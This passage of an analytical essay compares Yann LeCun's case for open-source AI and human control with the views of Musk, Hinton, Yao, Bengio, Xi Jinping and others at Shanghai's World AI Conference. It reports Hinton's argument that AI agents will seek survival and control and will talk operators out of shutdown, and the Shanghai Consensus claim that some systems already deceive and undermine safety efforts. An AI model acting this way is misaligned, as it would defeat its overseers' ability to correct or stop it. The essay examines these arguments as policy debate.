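Chinese developers could not use ChatGPT in 2023, as Ding mentioned at the hearing, but they could download open weights from anywhere and build on them. LeCun's complaint about a few American companies was therefore a practical concern for many people at the conference. *Keep Open Source Free*, a November 2023 essay by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, argued that restricting open source would make it harder for other countries to catch up with the United States.

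LeCun argued differently in Washington, where he told the senators that releasing AI tools would help America improve its models faster than others, including "potential adversaries", could build on them. The two arguments are compatible if openness helps everyone but helps the leader most. However, the Washington argument has proved a poor forecast about open models.

Yang Zhilin, the founder of the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, also spoke at the 2023 opening ceremony. Two years later, Yu Haoyuan (2025), in *Open-source AI Path to Inclusiveness*, celebrated Moonshot's Kimi K2, along with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models, as open challengers to closed Western AI. At the 2025 Shanghai conference, Alibaba announced that its Qwen models had been downloaded more than 400 million times and adapted into over 140,000 variants, overtaking Llama (Li, 2025, *【2025WAIC】阿里云叶杰平:承诺将核心模型开源开放*, "Alibaba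 Cloud's Ye Jieping: a promise to open the core models"). By 2026 the most advanced open models came from Chinese laboratories.

Chinese writers had also begun to bring openness into discussions of world politics. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University argued in *Beijing Review* in July 2026 that AI should be a public resource and not a tool for a few countries to monopolise, and recommended open source code as one way to achieve that. But *Open-Source AI* (2025), a Chinese research report, described increasingly fierce disputes over the risks of open models and over what "open source" should mean.

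### The 2026 keynote at the United Nations

At UN Open Source Week in 2026, LeCun again called open platforms "the only way", but this time to national sovereignty over AI and a diversity of languages, cultures and political opinions. He argued that most countries cannot afford to build their own large models. He still called open software more secure, but safety was no longer his main argument. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) gives a transcript of his remarks.

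The word "only" is easier to defend here, because a country that depends on a foreign company's closed model can lose access to it, but nobody can take back weights the country has already downloaded.

LeCun dismissed fears about cyberattacks and biological weapons as "very widely overstated" and compared restricting AI to restricting the printing press in the 15th century. At the VivaTech trade fair in Paris that year, he added that email had brought spam and scams and that people had fixed those problems. The printing press is a fair comparison for a machine that passes on what is in books, but LeCun also told the UN audience that language models are smart at coding, where they can invent new things "a little bit". An attacker can use that skill directly.

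His practical proposal was Project Tapestry. He started it with colleagues at the AI Alliance, a non-profit that promotes open-source AI, after Meta's leaders showed little interest in the idea. Each participant would train a copy of a shared model on its own computers, using texts it keeps private. It would send the others only parameter vectors, the lists of numbers the model has learned. The group would combine these into one model, which anyone could then adapt for a particular population.

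Researchers and companies from the European Union, India, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere attended a first workshop in Paris in May. Tapestry would reduce dependence on companies like Meta that may change their minds. But LeCun admitted that the models countries had built for themselves so far were good but "not great". He also said that people will "just use the best system that's around", so for his plan to work, the volunteers will have to build better systems than the companies do.

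## How did LeCun's view compare with those of other speakers in Shanghai?

Among the speakers at the 2023 opening ceremony, only LeCun and Musk are on record as discussing whether machines might one day dominate or outmatch people. They disagreed about regulation but did not debate it. Huanqiu describes separate slots for Musk, LeCun and Andrew Yao. Most other speakers that week talked about business, robots or electricity.

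### LeCun and Musk on regulation

On 8 July *Wen Hui Bao* printed LeCun's remarks in Chinese, in the first person and at greater length than any of the five reports of the dialogue. In this version, LeCun said that some people want strict regulation of AI as a whole because they fear the results, and that he completely disagreed. He then called open source the only way to make AI platforms safe. He also named objective-driven AI, so he did present that design in Shanghai. Its objectives would make a system honest and submissive to people, and he called designing them an arduous engineering challenge.

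This is an edited text, not a transcript. In one passage, LeCun recommends bigger language models as the best route to human-level AI, which contradicts his usual view and Stephanie Li's report. He was probably describing other people's opinion, with the attribution lost in translation or editing. The passages on regulation and open source are more trustworthy because they agree with Li's report.

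Musk told the conference that the computing power of machines was growing explosively, so humans were doing a shrinking share of all the thinking on Earth. He said that AGI could be smarter than all humans and deserved attention, though Tesla was not working on it. He asked the audience to imagine tens of thousands or even millions of advanced computers running such an intelligence. This "superintelligence" would be more capable than people and would carry risk, he said, so it needed oversight to keep it working in an orderly way (*Wen Hui Bao*, 7 July).

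That ratio does not show that people will lose control. LeCun also expected machines to surpass people, but he trusted guardrails to keep people in charge. Neither man thought that very capable AI would be safe automatically, but Musk wanted regulators involved, while LeCun trusted engineers working in the open.

It is harder to judge from the Shanghai remarks alone how far apart Musk and LeCun were. Musk did not propose a particular rule or regulator in any of the accounts, and LeCun was objecting to strict regulation, so a modest set of rules might have satisfied both. But they clearly disagreed outside Shanghai, since Musk had signed the March letter calling for a pause and LeCun had not.

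LeCun's and Musk's views can't be compared on timing because the reports include no date from Musk for superintelligence. He did predict that Tesla's cars might drive themselves fully later that year.

### The other scientists in 2023

The other scientists are harder to compare with LeCun, because several of them are not on record as having discussed human control at all.

| Speaker | How near is very capable AI? | Does it threaten human control? | What should people do? |
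|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | No date reported in Shanghai; years or decades, he said elsewhere | Guardrails can prevent domination | Build in objectives; keep platforms open |
| Musk | No date reported | It carries risk | Regulate it |
| Zhang Bo | ChatGPT is a step towards AGI, but only in language | Spoke of errors, not of a takeover | Understand how models work; build controllable AI |
| Andrew Yao | A long way to go | Nothing reported | Give robots senses and let them learn |
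| Dai Qionghai | A new stage in about ten years | Nothing reported | Build better chips; learn from the brain |

Zhang Bo, the honorary dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, came closest to LeCun's subject. He had asked ChatGPT for the words of Tsinghua's school song, and it made them up. He typed in the correct lyrics, but it still invented them when he asked again later. He concluded that such models are bound to make mistakes, do not detect them and are hard to correct. Their answers also change greatly with the wording of the question. Even their developers could not explain where their abilities came from, and Zhang thought that finding out was the key to further progress.

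LeCun had made a similar complaint in Beijing a month earlier, when he called language models uncontrollable. Zhang wanted scientists to work out what happens inside the models, whereas LeCun wanted to replace the models. Zhang also called for "safe, trustworthy, controllable and reliable" AI, but by "controllable" he seems to have meant that a system gives correct results and does what its users require. A chatbot that invents song lyrics is making an error rather than trying to escape human control, but if its developers cannot get it to stop, that is a reason to doubt that they could correct something worse.

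Yao said the next important goal was a robot with several senses that could teach itself new skills in different surroundings. In CGTN's *Exclusive interview with Turing Award laureate Chi-Chih Yao* (2023), he called "embodied AGI" the next step after language models. He therefore agreed with LeCun that AI needs more than text. But Yao praised a Tsinghua colleague, Gao Yang, for speeding up reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and reward, so that a robot could learn a skill in hours instead of months. He thought this had shifted a long-running argument about whether to pursue the method at all in its favour. LeCun is a well-known sceptic of reinforcement learning, so the two disagreed on this point, though not about safety.

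Yao's silence about control does not show that he agreed with LeCun. In October 2023 he, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened a meeting of scientists at Ditchley Park in England. According to Tsinghua AIR, which Zhang headed, Yao signed a statement there calling for coordinated global action to keep uncontrolled frontier AI from posing intolerable risks to humanity.

Zhang Ya-Qin is an even clearer case. He had signed the statement on extinction in May, yet according to *Wen Hui Bao*, when answering a question about cinema at the July conference, he reassured a film director that large models were tools and that people would still supply the creativity.

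The forum on 7 July was about the opportunities and risks of the AGI industry in the age of large models, a topic close to LeCun's. The risks that *Wen Hui Bao* reported were mostly shortages. Dai Qionghai, a Tsinghua engineer, called computing power the biggest bottleneck. He hoped that chips using light as well as electricity would cut the coal needed to power a game by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, from a ton to a gram. Wang Yu, also of Tsinghua, calculated that if all 1.4 billion people in China used large models, the country would need at least a thousand times the computing power it had. The newspaper did not report any discussion of control, though other speakers may have raised it.

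David Patterson, another Turing Award winner, also spoke mainly about energy, but he recommended RISC-V, an open design for computer chips, because no company owns it and anyone may use it for free. LeCun made the same argument about ownership, but he added the much bigger claim that openness makes AI safe.

Yicai Global captioned its photograph of Harry Shum and Saifur Rahman, the president of the engineers' association IEEE, as a discussion of AI safety, while Yicai's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation in the Age of AI* (2023) announced a talk about cooperation and training. Neither quotes the conversation, so little can be said about it. Jianwei Zhang, a robotics researcher, gave a plenary talk on the prospects of AGI and its "Challenges of Safety and Ethics", but Crossmodal Learning's *Prof. Dr. Jianwei Zhang at World AI Conference* (2023) gives only the talk's title.

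Officials and companies had other priorities. Xu Xiaolan, a vice minister of industry, spoke about combining AI with manufacturing (Information Office of Shanghai Municipality). Ken Hu of Huawei wanted large models to serve every industry, and Tencent's Tang Daosheng said that a general model could solve 70% to 80% of the problems across a hundred settings and still not fully meet a company's needs in any one of them (*Wen Hui Bao*). These remarks don't contradict LeCun, since the speakers were selling or promoting AI and whether it might escape human control was not their subject.

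### Hinton, Yao and the scientists' statement in 2025

Safety became a much larger part of the conference after 2023. In 2024 the organisers added "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to its name, and Premier Li Qiang opened it. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, held a forum there on the most advanced systems (Concordia AI, 2024). The 2025 conference had the first plenary session devoted explicitly to safety, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025).

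In a keynote on 26 July 2025, Hinton argued that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, will want to survive and gain more control because both help them achieve the goals people give them. This is the reasoning behind Russell's coffee robot. Hinton also rejected the idea that people could simply switch such agents off, which had been one of LeCun's main reassurances. He said the agents would talk their operators out of it as easily as an adult manipulates a three-year-old.

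Hinton compared humanity to someone keeping a tiger cub as a pet. The owner has to either train it not to attack or get rid of it, and Hinton thought getting rid of AI was impossible (Yicai Global).

LeCun's obvious answer is that a machine, unlike a tiger, isn't born with appetites and has only the objectives its designers give it. That is a good objection to the comparison, but a weaker one to Hinton's argument, in which the drive to survive comes from those assigned goals. If getting rid of AI is impossible, Hinton's only remaining option is to train it to be safe, which is fairly close to LeCun's guardrails, though Hinton was much less sure that anyone knew how to do it.

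He also wanted countries to share what they learned about keeping AI under control, since no government wants an AI takeover. This is a narrower kind of openness than LeCun's, because a laboratory can publish a safety method without publishing the model.

Yao's views had become more urgent. In an interview reported in *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025), he said that AGI was arriving faster than expected, and that safety mattered all the more because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. Yao won his Turing Award for the theory of computation, so he is well placed to judge what a guarantee requires. LeCun had claimed such a guarantee for objective-driven AI but gave no proof.

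Just before the conference, on 22–25 July, Hinton, Bengio, Yao and others met in Shanghai for another round of the talks that had begun at Ditchley Park. Their statement, the Shanghai Consensus, warned that advanced AI "may deceive humans and escape our control". It said that some existing systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' safety efforts. It asked for assurance from developers that their systems were safe, red lines that outsiders could verify, and more research into AI that is safe by design. LeCun says his own approach would produce such AI.

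The Shanghai Consensus came from a private meeting, so it was not the conference's position. The change between 2023 and 2025 is also partly explained by who was invited, because Hinton, Bengio and Russell had long held these views. Yao is better evidence of a change of mind, at least about timing, since he spoke at both events. So is Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's top leaders on AI in April 2025 and had not previously spoken in public about the safety of the most advanced systems. He warned the 2025 conference that an AI in charge of its own training might develop beyond what people could predict or control.

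### Xi Jinping and the meaning of human control

In 2026 Bengio told the conference that safety verification should be mandatory, according to Daily News' *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (2026). He also called for standard methods of managing risk and a fair distribution of the gains. Mandatory checks are hard to reconcile with LeCun's 2023 remarks, unless the checks are too light to count as strict regulation.

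Like LeCun, Xi Jinping encouraged open source in his speech that July. He also wanted AI to remain "always under human control", but he did not present open source as the way to keep control. The *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026) discusses open source under innovation and economic growth. For safety, Xi relied on laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses. LeCun had forecast that people would stay in control, whereas Xi described control as something governments must work to secure.

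The phrase "human control" is also broader in Chinese official usage than in Hinton's warnings. Arcesati explains in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that *kekong* ("controllable") has long been a standard word in Chinese AI policy. It can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology over foreign. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, extended human control to preserving people's judgement and power. A country could therefore fail to keep AI "under human control" without any machine trying to take over, for example if people let AI do too much of their thinking.

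Xi also used a more specific word, *shikong* ("loss of control"). Arcesati knows of no earlier time he applied it specifically to AI. She thinks it probably refers to systems going wrong, but she is not sure that China's leaders share the worries of foreign safety researchers.

Attendees came away with different impressions. Paul Triolo heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". Alvin Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that in practice safety meant security and control of information, including keeping AI away from politically sensitive topics. Graylin found that the laboratories mostly did not prioritize the risk of losing control of AI, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports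 that the regulator had also drawn attention to this risk by September.

LeCun's case for open source conflicts with this control of information. He objected to a few companies deciding what everyone reads, and the same objection applies to a government that decides what every assistant may say. Open weights also make these rules hard to enforce, because users can retrain a model to discuss forbidden subjects. Kendra Schaefer, a China technology analyst who commented on the speech alongside Arcesati, took it as a sign that Beijing was not ready to give up open source, but she expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.
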